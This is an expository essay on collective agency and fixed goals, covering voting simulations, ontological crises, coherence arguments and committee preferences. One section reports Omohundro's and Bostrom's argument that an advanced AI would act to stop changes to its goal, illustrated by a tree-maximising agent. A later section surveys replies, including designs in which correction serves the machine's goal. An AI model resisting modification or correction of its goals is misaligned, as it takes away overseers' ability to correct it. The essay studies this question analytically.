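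Termites that always build wherever they feel a draught will build in different places on different days, but their policy is the same. If an experimenter made building at a draught enlarge the hole, these termites would keep building, while an agent that wanted a closed nest and understood the change would stop. By the theorem, their colony is not a non-trivial agent in any simpler model that keeps all the information the workers respond to. A real colony might still qualify if its workers learn from the results of their building. One could also include natural selection in the system, since it can replace a harmful rule over many generations.

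### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Real groups will rarely match a one-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely different voting rules come to it. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, between 99 and 412 in each. Every country votes on how much it will pollute. If q is the country's own pollution and Q is the total for all five, a citizen's utility is

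U = aq − bq² − dQ².

The first term is the benefit of polluting, the second is the cost that depends on the country's own pollution, and the third is the cost that depends on the world total. The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. Jørgensen and colleagues then lowered a for many citizens by different amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium.

In the simpler model each country is one agent with a utility of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². Setting the derivative to zero gives the country's choice,

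q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q.

A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how changes in citizens' preferences affect A/B for each country. Jørgensen and colleagues tested it on 500 new interventions and compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before the intervention.

| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
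|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism asks citizens to report their utility functions and picks the pollution level with the highest total, much as the bakery adds up euros. In its usual form, each citizen pays for any loss his report causes the others, so nobody can gain by lying. The sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as each individual function, with A as the sum of the a's and likewise for B and D, so the country is exactly an agent of the assumed kind. Jørgensen and colleagues knew this before they ran the simulation, so the result is mainly a check that their method works. The small remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning.

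Under median voting, citizens vote for the level they like best and the country adopts the one in the middle. A single utility function of the assumed form may not describe the results. For example, if three citizens want levels of 4, 5 and 9, the country chooses 5. It still chooses 5 if a campaign persuades the third citizen to want only 6, although the level that maximises total utility would normally fall. But each simulated country has at least 99 citizens with a fairly even spread of preferences, so a change that affects many of them will usually move the median in a regular way. This is probably why the network could predict it so well.

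The random-dictator rule picks one citizen from each country and lets that person's preferences decide. After each draw, the country behaves exactly like one rational agent, but a different draw may produce an agent with different wishes. Knowing the whole population's preferences is little help in predicting which agent a draw will produce. Even the baseline's error was nearly four times as large as under the other rules. The network did slightly worse than the baseline, perhaps because it learned accidental features of the draws in its training examples. The simulation also scored predictions of a single pollution level. A model that instead treated the country as a random draw from many agents, and predicted how widely its choices would vary, might have described it well, though not as one agent with one goal.

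The simulation used the same citizens under all three rules, so it can show that the aggregation rule itself affects how well a one-agent model works. It can't show that real countries behave like agents. Jørgensen and colleagues say they put simplicity before realism, and they call the exercise a proof of concept. They studied one artificial population and gave the countries a utility function of the same shape as the citizens'. Pollution is a single quantity, and each citizen's preferences over it are single-peaked, so Condorcet cycles couldn't occur. A vote on plans like the bakery's would be a much harder test of a majority rule.

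The baseline also ignores the intervention, so almost any sensible use of the information about preferences should beat it under the first two rules. A fairer comparison would be with a network trained to predict pollution directly, without a utility function for each country. If that network did just as well on new interventions, the agent model's low errors alone would be weak evidence for treating countries as agents. The agent model could still be more useful for questions such as how one country would respond to another's new policy, and an experiment could compare the two models on those questions.

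### Where to draw the boundary

All these tests begin after somebody has decided what belongs to the group. One can draw a boundary around the actor alone and find an agent that pursues high predictions, or around the actor and critic together and find one that pursues reward. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency in general. They say that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a reference frame, which is a set of four commitments made by the observer:

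- where the boundary between the system and its surroundings lies
- which variables the observer uses to decide whether an action originates in the system
- what distinguishes a meaningful goal from an empty one
- which changes in behaviour count as adapting to circumstances.

An agent's boundary can depend on the activity. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person's stick may belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. An observer also needs a further principle to rule out empty goals, since one can credit a broken thermostat with wanting the 20 degrees it always sets, or Dennett's lectern with wanting to stay where it is. One can regard a rule that gives different outputs for different inputs as adaptive because the outputs vary, or as fixed because the rule stays the same. The termites that always build at a draught are adaptive in the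 first frame but not in the second, and the definition of a non-trivial agent uses the second, which is stricter.

Observers could describe a firm run entirely by AI programs in several such ways. If the programs bid for tasks and pay each other for the results, an economist can call the firm a market. If the firm continually forecasts demand and corrects its forecasts, a cognitive scientist can call it a predictor that reduces its own errors. A shareholder can call it a profit maximiser. One might conclude that the firm has no goal other than the one each observer chooses to see.

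But some of the descriptions are compatible. The market description explains which program gets a task, and the firm as a whole could still maximise profit through such a market, as a country can maximise total utility through a vote. The other two conflict if both are meant to state the firm's overriding goal. For example, the firm might have to choose between a contract with perfectly predictable orders and a volatile one with much higher expected profits. It would take the first if it cared only about reducing its forecasting errors, and the second if it cared only about expected profit. Its choice would be evidence against one of the two descriptions.

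Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choice of frame arbitrary. The word can mean that the system itself doesn't determine the choice, or that every choice is equally good. Their examples support only the first, weaker meaning. They describe their argument as philosophical, without a formal proof. They also leave open how to select a frame, though they suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle. By that principle, some boundaries are plainly bad. Pettit's example of an arbitrary group is the people who have even telephone numbers. Anyone can draw a boundary around them, but treating them as one agent wouldn't help predict how they respond to a new tax.

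Even after an observer has discarded the bad frames, non-identifiability can leave several that predict equally well. Two good frames may also describe different systems, such as the actor and the whole learner, and both goals can be correct. Attributing a goal to a group is therefore incomplete until the observer specifies the group and the changes that the attribution should cover, but it is not arbitrary once they have done so.

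A group can appear to have a new goal if we don't specify which parts belong to it. Suppose the automated firm moves its riskiest trades into a subsidiary that it still controls. An observer who stops counting those trades may say that the firm has become cautious, even though the firm and its subsidiary together take the same risks as before.

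## What a fixed goal is, and the case for assuming one

Once an observer has decided which parts belong to a system and which goal best predicts its behaviour, the claim that this goal is fixed can still mean several things. A goal can stay the same

- over time, if the system would make the same choices next year as now in the same circumstances and with the same information
- across contexts, if on any one day the system pursues the same outcome whatever the circumstances
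- through self-modification, if the system would keep the goal when it had the chance to rewrite it
- through a change in its picture of the world, if the goal survives when the system replaces the categories in which the goal was stated.

Four invented organisations show that none of these implies another. For decades, an ambulance service has tried to save lives on emergency calls and to save money on routine journeys. A state railway tries to serve every town, and its board would never give up that aim, but parliament replaces the railway's statute with one that requires it to make a profit. A small press has always published poetry, though its owners would switch to cookbooks tomorrow if the founder's will allowed it. The members of a medical society founded in 1800 want to cure dropsy, a swelling caused by fluid. Doctors later come to see dropsy as a symptom of heart, kidney and liver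 disease, and the society has to decide which of these its goal covers.

| Is the goal the same | over time? | across contexts? | through self-modification? | in a new picture of the world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance service | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Railway | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poetry press | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dropsy society | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

A long record of steady behaviour is therefore limited evidence of a fixed goal. For example, if a press has published poetry for a century, that doesn't show what its owners would do if they were free to choose again.

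### When the terms of a goal stop applying

The dropsy society faces an "ontological crisis", a term used in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world. If its utility function assigns numbers to those states, and the agent then adopts a better model with different states, the function no longer defines its preferences. One of de Blanc's examples is a machine that models the world using only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It defines temperature by the movement of atoms, but in a quantum model atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

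De Blanc suggests translating the goal with a map φ, which gives, for each state s in the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state o in the old one. The new utility function is then

U_new(s) = Σ over old states o of φ(o | s) × U_old(o).

He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. A computer program searches for φ and a second map in the opposite direction, choosing the pair that makes each model simulate the other as closely as possible. For example, the agent can predict the result of a step right directly in the five-place model, or it can translate its position into the four-place model, predict the result there and translate back. With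 good maps, the two predictions nearly agree.

In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle place about equally between the old second and third. The translated goal gives 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other place, as most people would expect.

The result is harder to interpret if the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places. The same map would then give 1 to the new fourth place and about ½ to the middle one, so a goal with one acceptable place would become a goal with a best place and a half-acceptable one. The original goal doesn't determine whether these are the same goal, and another map would have produced a different result. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it is impractical for large models. An agent could avoid the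 problem if its goal concerned only its sensory input, because the format of that input stays the same. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the world, and such an agent might manipulate its input instead.

Only a system with a model of the world can have this kind of crisis. The dropsy society can have one, but a termite colony probably can't, because nothing in it represents a finished nest.

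### The vocabulary of goals

Suppose a controller heats a building every morning and cools it every afternoon. An observer who has only the words "heat" and "cool" must say that its goal changes at noon. An observer who can mention temperature can say that it keeps the building at 20 degrees all day. The single goal is the better description because it also predicts that the controller will heat the building on a cold afternoon. Similarly, one could say that the ambulance service has always had the single goal of saving lives where they are at risk and saving money otherwise.

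If the vocabulary includes dates, one can merge any sequence of goals into a single one. Let U_t be the goal that an observer attributes to a system on date t, and define

V(s, t) = U_t(s).

The function V never changes, so a company that pursued growth until 2010 and profit afterwards counts as having always wanted growth until 2010 and profit afterwards. But nobody could have used V to predict the switch, because an observer had to see the switch before writing V down. V is empty in the same way as Shah's utility function, except that it depends on dates instead of histories.

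Dated goals aren't always empty, however. Suppose a building should be at 16 degrees until seven in the morning and at 20 degrees after that. A controller that has one goal until seven and another after will leave the boiler off until seven. A controller that minimises the squared error over the whole day will start earlier, because being slightly too warm at a quarter to seven adds less to the total error than being much too cold at a quarter past. Its preparations are evidence that the later target was already part of its goal. An observer could look for similar preparations in the company's accounts for 2009.

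Histories can have the same effect as dates. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston if he has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if he has just come from Philadelphia. His preference becomes constant if one counts "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as different states. Wentworth notes that one can always remove this kind of dependence by splitting states enough times.

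The claim that a goal is fixed can therefore be false only if someone has first restricted which goals count. For an ant colony choosing between nest sites, an observer might allow only rankings that depend on darkness and entrance width. Ants' nest choices also depend on how harsh their surroundings are, so the colony's ranking is not fixed in terms of those two features alone. It may be fixed once harshness is included, and this can be tested as long as the observer chooses the features before seeing the results.

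### Why a capable agent would keep its goal

The best-known argument for assuming a fixed goal comes from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He describes tendencies that he expects in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless something counteracts them, including a tendency to protect the utility function from modification. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) into a general thesis that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals. One of these is keeping the final goal intact, which he calls goal-content integrity.

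The argument needs four premises:

1. The system represents its goal.
2. It foresees that some event would change the goal.
3. It judges the change by the goal it has now.
4. It can prevent the change.

Suppose an agent wants as many trees as possible and expects to plant 1,000. If somebody changed it to want lawns, it would plant 50. The changed agent would be content, but the present agent counts trees, so it has a reason to stop the change. In general, let U be the present utility function and U′ the proposed one, and let π and π′ be the best policies for each. Since π is the best policy for U,

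E[U | π] ≥ E[U | π′].

An agent cannot get better results, judged by its present goal, by switching to a different goal, as long as the change affects only the agent's own policy. This condition can fail when others can see the agent's goal and react to it. A merchant known to care more about never paying blackmailers than about his money may never be blackmailed, so he may keep more money than a merchant who cares only about money. Omohundro also allows that some exceptional systems would want to modify their utility functions.

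The premises were written with AI systems in mind, and distributed systems vary in which ones they meet. A chartered organisation represents a goal in its charter, but colonies and markets have nothing comparable, so the argument fails for them. The other premises are still worth checking because a system can sometimes get the effect of one premise without meeting another.

Foresight is also mostly confined to organisations. No ant predicts that a change in recruitment will alter which nests the colony prefers. Traders try to predict new regulations, but they do so to learn how their own investments will be affected. The directors of a company can anticipate a takeover bid or a proposed amendment. They may overlook slower changes, such as the replacement of a few members of staff each year, because these never appear on an agenda.

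The most problematic premise is that a system judges changes by its present goal. The drivers in Braess's example judged the new link by its effect on their own trips, not on the potential Φ. A company's directors are supposed to judge an amendment by the charter, but they may judge it by its effect on their careers and bonuses. If their preferences form a cycle like that of the bakery's owners, the board has no single present goal to judge by. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals before they protect them. In *AGI 08 Talk: The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he gives the example of a machine that is meant to play both chess and checkers and has to decide how much weight to give each game. An organisation whose members disagree about the weights may never clarify its goals.

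Many organisations can at least make changes difficult, for example by requiring a two-thirds majority for amendments, although the railway's board could do nothing about parliament. In a market, the exchange operator or a regulator usually has the power to change or keep the rules. More surprisingly, honeybee workers keep their colony from shifting towards the workers' own reproduction by eating one another's eggs, without representing the colony's goal or foreseeing its loss. A distributed system can therefore have a stable goal for reasons unrelated to Omohundro's argument, but the evidence for that stability then has to come from studying the bees, since the argument gives no reason to expect it.

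### Paying to go in circles

Another argument for assuming a fixed goal is that a system without one wastes resources. The man with circular preferences about fruit lost three pennies, and preferences that change over time can be just as expensive. Suppose a man prefers a red hat on odd days and a blue hat on even days, and will pay a penny to swap. A hatter who trades with him every day earns 365 pennies a year, and the man still owns one hat. If competitors, predators or natural selection eliminate systems that waste resources this way, one would expect the survivors to behave as if they had one stable utility function.

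But whether the man has wasted his money depends on the terms we use to describe his goal. If he cares only about which hat he has, he paid 365 pennies for nothing. If he wants to wear red on odd days and blue on even ones, he got what he wanted every day for a penny. The argument can't show that goals are constant over time, because it counts the payments as losses only if we have already ruled out goals that refer to the date.

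A small theorem offered by a commenter on Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) relies on the same assumption. Let A(i, j) be the amount an agent would pay to move from situation i to situation j, with a negative amount meaning that it demands payment. Suppose that the amounts never add up to more than zero over a series of moves that ends where it began, so nobody can make money by leading the agent in a circle. If the agent would pay 3 to move from situation 1 to situation 2, and 2 to move from situation 2 to situation 3, it must demand at least 5 to return to situation 1. Its preferences therefore can't be circular. The commenter points out that the notation already assumes that the agent's preferences don't depend on time, since A has no time variable.

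The pressure is also weaker against a single change than against repeated ones. If the man changes from red to blue only once, the hatter earns one penny. Someone who foresaw the change could buy the blue hat from him cheaply beforehand and sell it back at a higher price, but only once. And the argument doesn't favour any particular goal. As Eliezer Yudkowsky says in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, any consistent ordering of the options is enough to avoid paying to go in circles.

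Currency markets show both the pressure toward consistency and its limits. Suppose a euro buys 1.10 dollars, a dollar buys 150 yen, and 160 yen buy a euro. A trader who changes one euro into dollars, the dollars into yen, and the yen back into euros gets 165/160, or about 1.03, euros. Traders who exploit the difference move the exchange rates until it disappears. This makes the rates consistent with one another at any given moment, but they can all be different the next day.

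### Committees that can refuse

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth mainly argues that a system can avoid being exploited without having a utility function. Suppose a two-member committee orders pizza and changes its order only if neither member objects. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so whichever pizza they have, the member who prefers it vetoes a swap for the other kind. Nobody can exploit this committee through a series of trades, because it never accepts a trade that makes either member worse off.

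The committee doesn't necessarily give the two pizzas equal utility. Thornley explains why, using a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who values them equally should prefer the egg if it comes with an extra dollar. But many people who can't choose between the egg and the album still couldn't choose with the dollar added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with the dollar, even though the egg with the dollar is better than the egg alone.

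According to Wentworth, a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that have gaps but no cycles, if the number of options is finite. He also applies the idea to financial markets, where traders accept only deals that don't make them worse off. The market's overall demand depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders. If a temporary boom in gold makes the people who like gold richer, they still have more to spend after the price returns to its old level, so the market's demand is different at the same prices. Economists say such a market has no representative agent, meaning no single imaginary person whose preferences would explain its behaviour.

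Thornley examines the theorems that people usually cite to show that an agent must maximise expected utility or else follow a dominated strategy, and finds that none of them proves this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, but it doesn't cover dominated strategies. One of the conditions is completeness, which rules out preferential gaps. A committee with vetoes has such gaps, so the question is whether they leave it worse off.

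Gaps in a committee's preferences can leave it with a worse option than one it could have had, if it is careless. Suppose a collector can take an egg now or go on to a second choice, between an album and the same egg with a scratch. He prefers the perfect egg to the scratched one, but has a preference gap between the album and either egg. He might therefore pass up the perfect egg and end up choosing the scratched one. Thornley proposes a rule against choosing any option that is worse than one already turned down. Under this rule, the collector must take the album once he has passed up the perfect egg. If he knows in advance what he will be offered and can plan ahead, the rule protects him from every such sequence and never makes him act against a preference. To follow the rule, a group needs a record of the options it has turned down, and a company can use its minutes.

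### The case for signing a contract

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that a committee whose members have vetoes avoids sure losses but misses sure gains, so its members have a reason to turn it into a utility maximiser.

| Pizza | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
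| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David have one pizza, and a few times in the evening they can exchange it for another with a random topping. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Before the offers start, they could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with a certain probability, set so that anchovy is as likely as before. If the contract moves ten percentage points of probability from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni, pepperoni becomes ten points more likely and mushroom ten points less likely, which raises each man's expected utility by 0.1.

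Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is available whenever an option lies in a gap between a worse and a better one. Once the members have signed all the contracts that benefit them, the committee has complete preferences and behaves like a single utility maximiser. They conclude that if markets have no representative agent, someone should be able to get rich by arranging the missing contracts.

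They also list weak points in the argument. The traders consider only the next pizza while trading, but they think about the whole evening when they sign. If they planned ahead throughout, the value of a mushroom pizza would depend on the time, since it might be useful for a later exchange but useless when no more offers are coming. John and David might also disagree about which offers are likely or how to share the gains.

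Thornley replies that the committee could get these gains without a contract. It could follow what he calls the Caprice Rule and avoid any sequence of trades if another available sequence would be at least as good for every member and better for at least one. If John and David have a mushroom pizza and know that they will be able to trade it for anchovy, and then anchovy for pepperoni, they will make at least the first trade. Wentworth objects that real agents don't know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answers that they can estimate the probabilities and treat each trade as a lottery over what might follow. If they can't look ahead at all, they won't know what they have missed, so they will have no reason of their own to sign a contract. Natural selection or a designer might still favour committees that behave as if they had signed one.

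*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), by the philosopher Sami Petersen, gives formal conditions under which an agent with gaps in its preferences neither accepts sure losses nor passes up sure gains. A critic in the discussion of the article suspects that Petersen's rule merely fills in the missing preferences at the start. Thornley concedes a related point, that an agent following his own rule may not mind having its gaps filled, because the new preferences wouldn't lead it to do anything it now considers worse. Omohundro's argument therefore gives an agent a reason to keep its existing preferences, but not the gaps between them.

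Together, these replies show that a system can have gaps and still avoid being exploited, at least if it can plan ahead, so the threat of exploitation doesn't prove that it has one utility function. Wentworth and Lorell have shown that the system's members may still benefit from agreeing on one. The difficulty of reaching an agreement then matters, and Wentworth and Lorell say little about it. *Why do we assume that any AGI can meaningfully be described as a utility maximizer?* asks what it would mean for the United States to turn itself into a utility maximiser, and its writer can imagine this happening only if one person imposed his will on everyone else. The pizza contract is a gentler possibility, but two friends can sign it in a minute, while a country would have to negotiate over millions of vetoes and then bind people not yet born.

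### Whether advanced AI needs a fixed goal

In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asks why people who write about artificial general intelligence (AGI) assume that it will have one final goal that nothing inside it can change. In the usual picture, this goal directs all the system's abilities from outside, like a wrapper. The wrapper doesn't explain why the system is good at anything, since a system can't learn how to win at chess just by wanting to make paperclips. Human beings became far more capable than other apes without such a wrapper, and they often welcome changes in their goals. Nostalgebraist accepts that a system with a wrapper would protect it, but points out that this doesn't explain how the wrapper would arise. The question matters in practice because an AI without a wrapper might be uncertain about morality and open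 to persuasion, as people are.

Rob Bensinger answers the question of where the wrapper comes from by comparing an agent whose goals change to a group of agents fighting over resources. In his example, Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon. If human Alice keeps turning a switch on and the werewolf keeps turning it off, both waste their effort. Human Alice may therefore chain the werewolf up or look for a cure, or the two may agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal. An unstable agent can prefer stability because at each moment it would rather make its present goal permanent, even though its earlier and later selves disagree about which goal that should be.

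This is the strongest answer, because it explains how a system with shifting goals could end up with a fixed one. But it works only if the system in each phase can foresee the next phase and bind it. In democracies where two parties alternate in government, each party can easily foresee the other's return but can only partly bind it. Some of these democracies let an independent central bank set interest rates, which resembles Alice's compromise. But neither party can bind its successors on taxes, so the parties have kept reversing each other's tax policies for generations, leaving everyone somewhat worse off.

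Another answer is that much of the concern about AI doesn't depend on a fixed goal. A mind that kept changing its aims would still find money, knowledge and influence useful for most of them. Writers may assume a constant goal mainly because it simplifies the reasoning. On this view, a fixed goal is a convenient assumption, which is a much weaker claim than that capable systems have one.

Quintin Pope rejects the idea of a single goal. He thinks that learning systems acquire many values, which apply in different situations, and that a system's existing values can give it reasons to adopt a new one. For example, someone whose ordinary moral rules don't help them choose between charities may adopt utilitarianism for that purpose. If utilitarianism then implies that they should break a promise, their older values may lead them to restrict it to charity or reject it. On this account, a system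 protects what it already values, but its goals still change as it enters new areas. A later reviewer of the post doubts that there is any strong pull towards a fixed goal, because training data have so far made an enormous difference to what AI systems learn. The reviewer adds that the argument for such a pull would also imply that humans automatically act strategically, which they don't.

Roger Dearnaley points to designs, such as those of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI doesn't know its utility function and learns about it from people. If the machine fetches coffee and people tell it that they wanted tea, it updates its estimate of the function. An observer could describe this as a change of goal from coffee to tea, or as the machine learning more about the goal it has always had, which is to do what people want. Under the second description, the machine has no reason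 to resist correction, because the correction helps it pursue its fixed goal.

Jacob Pfau's answer is the most relevant to distributed systems. If hardware limits make it efficient to divide an AI's thinking among many parts, the parts might allocate resources through an internal market, and there need not be any pressure for that market to develop a single utility function. Pfau cites Wentworth's claims about financial markets in support. A year later, Wentworth withdrew his argument that financial markets don't maximise a single utility function. If Wentworth's later view is correct, the outcome depends on whether the AI's parts can make and enforce contracts with each other, which a designer could allow or prevent.

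## How a collective goal changes while its members' goals stay the same

A contract can turn the members of a group into a single decision-maker, but what the group favours can still change, because the best contract may require it to favour one member this year and another the next. Groups without a contract can change direction too, because their choices also depend on how patient the members are, the order in which they vote, the problem they are working on, and who has joined or left. All of these changes can happen while each member's goals stay the same. The drivers' goals also stay the same in Braess's example, but there the change in outcome requires someone to build a road.

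### Weights that follow the better forecaster

Suppose two neighbours, Ines and Karl, buy a household robot together and have to settle how it will divide its time between them. One approach is to have the robot maximise w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are their utility functions and the weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much each person counts. This has a strong justification if they agree about the probabilities of everything that might happen. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that every Pareto-optimal policy then maximises such a sum with fixed weights. (A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another.)

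Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that fixed weights are no longer enough when the owners have different beliefs. A Pareto-optimal robot must use each owner's own beliefs to judge what is good for that owner. It must also shift its weights towards whoever predicted its observations better:

new weight of owner j ∝ wⱼ × Pⱼ(what the robot has observed).

Here Pⱼ is the probability that owner j's beliefs gave in advance to those observations, given what the robot did.

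Suppose Ines and Karl start with equal weights of 0.5, and Ines puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.9 while Karl puts it at 0.3. If it rains, multiplying each weight by the forecast gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Ines and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for Karl. Dividing each by their sum, 0.60, gives Ines a new weight of 0.75 and Karl 0.25. If it stays dry, the products are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so Ines's weight falls to 0.125 and Karl's rises to 0.875. If both make the same forecasts every day, three wet days in a row raise Ines's weight to about 0.96.

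Karl might agree to this because, by his own forecast, he will probably gain from it. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) give an example of such gains in which a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. An even split is worth 20 to each. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a value of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

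No fixed weighting can match this. If Alice's weight is below ⅓, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever its colour. If her weight is above ⅔, she gets all of it, and in between they get half each. At exactly ⅓ or ⅔ the robot is indifferent between two of these divisions, but one person still can't expect more than 20. The cake's colour matters to them only because it settles a bet.

The proof uses an imaginary coin. If the coin lands heads, Alice's beliefs are true and the goal is to maximise her utility function. If it lands tails, the same holds for Bob. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal for the pair exactly when it is the best policy for this gamble, for some bias of the coin. An agent facing the gamble would use each observation to update, by Bayes' rule, its estimate of how the coin landed. Since the coin determines both whose beliefs are true and whose utility function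 counts, evidence for Alice's beliefs also leads the agent to give her utility function more weight.

After a wet week, the neighbours' robot spends more time at Ines's house, although the rain did not affect the housework in either home. The robot is still following the policy that both owners chose at the start, but an outsider who saw it before and after that week would naturally conclude that it had come to care more about Ines or that she had tampered with it. Critch adds that a person whose mind worked like such a mixture might experience the shift as finding the answer to a moral question.

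The theorem describes the best agreements, which real groups may not reach. It assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but people often revise a forecast when they learn that someone else's differs. If the owners' beliefs are the same, the weights don't change, which is Harsanyi's case. Owners may also misstate their beliefs to get better terms. After a wet week, Karl has lost his bet and would like to renegotiate. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful, provided both sides are still willing to honour them after the bets are settled.

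### The same bet in a market

Markets can shift weight towards better forecasters without an agreement about whose wishes should count. Suppose Ines and Karl each have 50 euros to spend on tickets that pay one euro if it rains and tickets that pay one euro if it stays dry. Each divides their money in proportion to their beliefs, so Ines puts 45 euros on rain and 5 on dry weather, while Karl puts 15 on rain and 35 on dry weather. Of the 100 euros, 60 are on rain, so a rain ticket costs 60 cents, and Ines gets 75 of them and Karl gets 25. If it rains, they end up with 75 and 25 euros, the same proportions as the robot's weights.

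If they make the same forecasts and bet the same way the next day, the price of a rain ticket will be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. An observer who reads the price as the market's belief would say the market has become more confident of rain, although neither trader has changed their forecast. Wealth also affects what the market supplies. If Ines likes coffee and Karl likes tea, the shops will now sell more coffee.

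Betting in proportion to one's beliefs follows the Kelly criterion, a rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. The market selection hypothesis holds that the best forecasters come to dominate markets. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), Lawrence Blume and David Easley's 2006 version implies that the surviving traders will all hold the same beliefs, which will approach the rational expectation. Blume and Easley's result applies to complete markets, where people can trade on every possible outcome.

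Whether the trader with the most accurate forecast comes to dominate also depends on how the traders differ. In the model of *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011), that trader comes to dominate if the traders disagree only about the average growth rate. The outcome is harder to predict when some are over-confident and others under-confident.

Selection for accuracy also doesn't favour any particular taste. If the best forecaster wants coffee, the market moves towards coffee, but it would have moved towards tea if Karl had been the better judge of the weather. An observer may therefore be right that markets' forecasts will improve over time, yet be unable to predict what those markets will produce.

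### Members with different patience

A group can reverse its plans even if its members agree about every fact. Suppose a couple make decisions about money by adding their utilities with equal weights. One has a discount factor of 0.9, so a benefit counts for 90 per cent as much if it comes one period later, and the other has a discount factor of 0.5. They can have 10 units of benefit at one date or 13 units one period later, and each enjoys the full amount.

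The patient partner would always wait, since 13 × 0.9 = 11.7 is more than 10. The impatient partner would always take the 10, because 13 × 0.5 is only 6.5. Moving both dates further into the future multiplies both sides of each comparison by the same number, so neither partner ever reverses. The couple's average does reverse:

| Periods until the 10 | Average value of the 10 | Average value of the 13 | The couple prefer |
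|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 9.10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.00 | 6.89 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.30 | 5.55 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 2.04 | 13 |

Ten periods in advance, the couple plan to wait for the 13, but when the time comes, they take the 10. At first, the patient partner's preference prevails because the impatient partner hardly cares about distant benefits. As the dates approach, the impatient partner's preference becomes strong enough to outweigh it. Neither partner has changed their mind or lacks self-control, although a friend who heard the plan and saw the result would probably conclude one or the other about the couple.

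Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, a working paper that they published in 2015, proved that the problem isn't peculiar to adding up utilities. They consider people who discount the future at constant but different rates and have to choose one stream of benefits for all of them. They ask for a collective utility function that meets three conditions:

- If every member prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
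- The group is time consistent, which for them means that its ranking of two streams doesn't depend on when they start or on periods in which they are the same.
- No single member's preferences determine the group's.

If a group has a smooth collective utility function and takes account of at least two members with different discount factors, it must be inconsistent over time or sometimes reject what every member wants. This doesn't hold if all the members have the same discount factor, or if the group is choosing over only two periods. The proof uses at least five periods, though Jackson and Yariv think three might be enough.

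If the couple adopt a compromise discount factor, such as 0.7, and stick to it, they will turn down some offers that both partners want. Suppose somebody offers them 48 units more now, 140 less next period and 100 more in the period after that. At a discount factor of 0.9 the offer is worth 48 − 126 + 81 = 3, and at 0.5 it is worth 48 − 70 + 25 = 3, so both partners want it. At 0.7 it is worth 48 − 98 + 49 = −1, so the couple turn it down. Jackson and Yariv show how to construct such an offer for any compromise. They also show that if no majority shares a discount factor, majority voting on unrestricted streams of benefits produces cycles.

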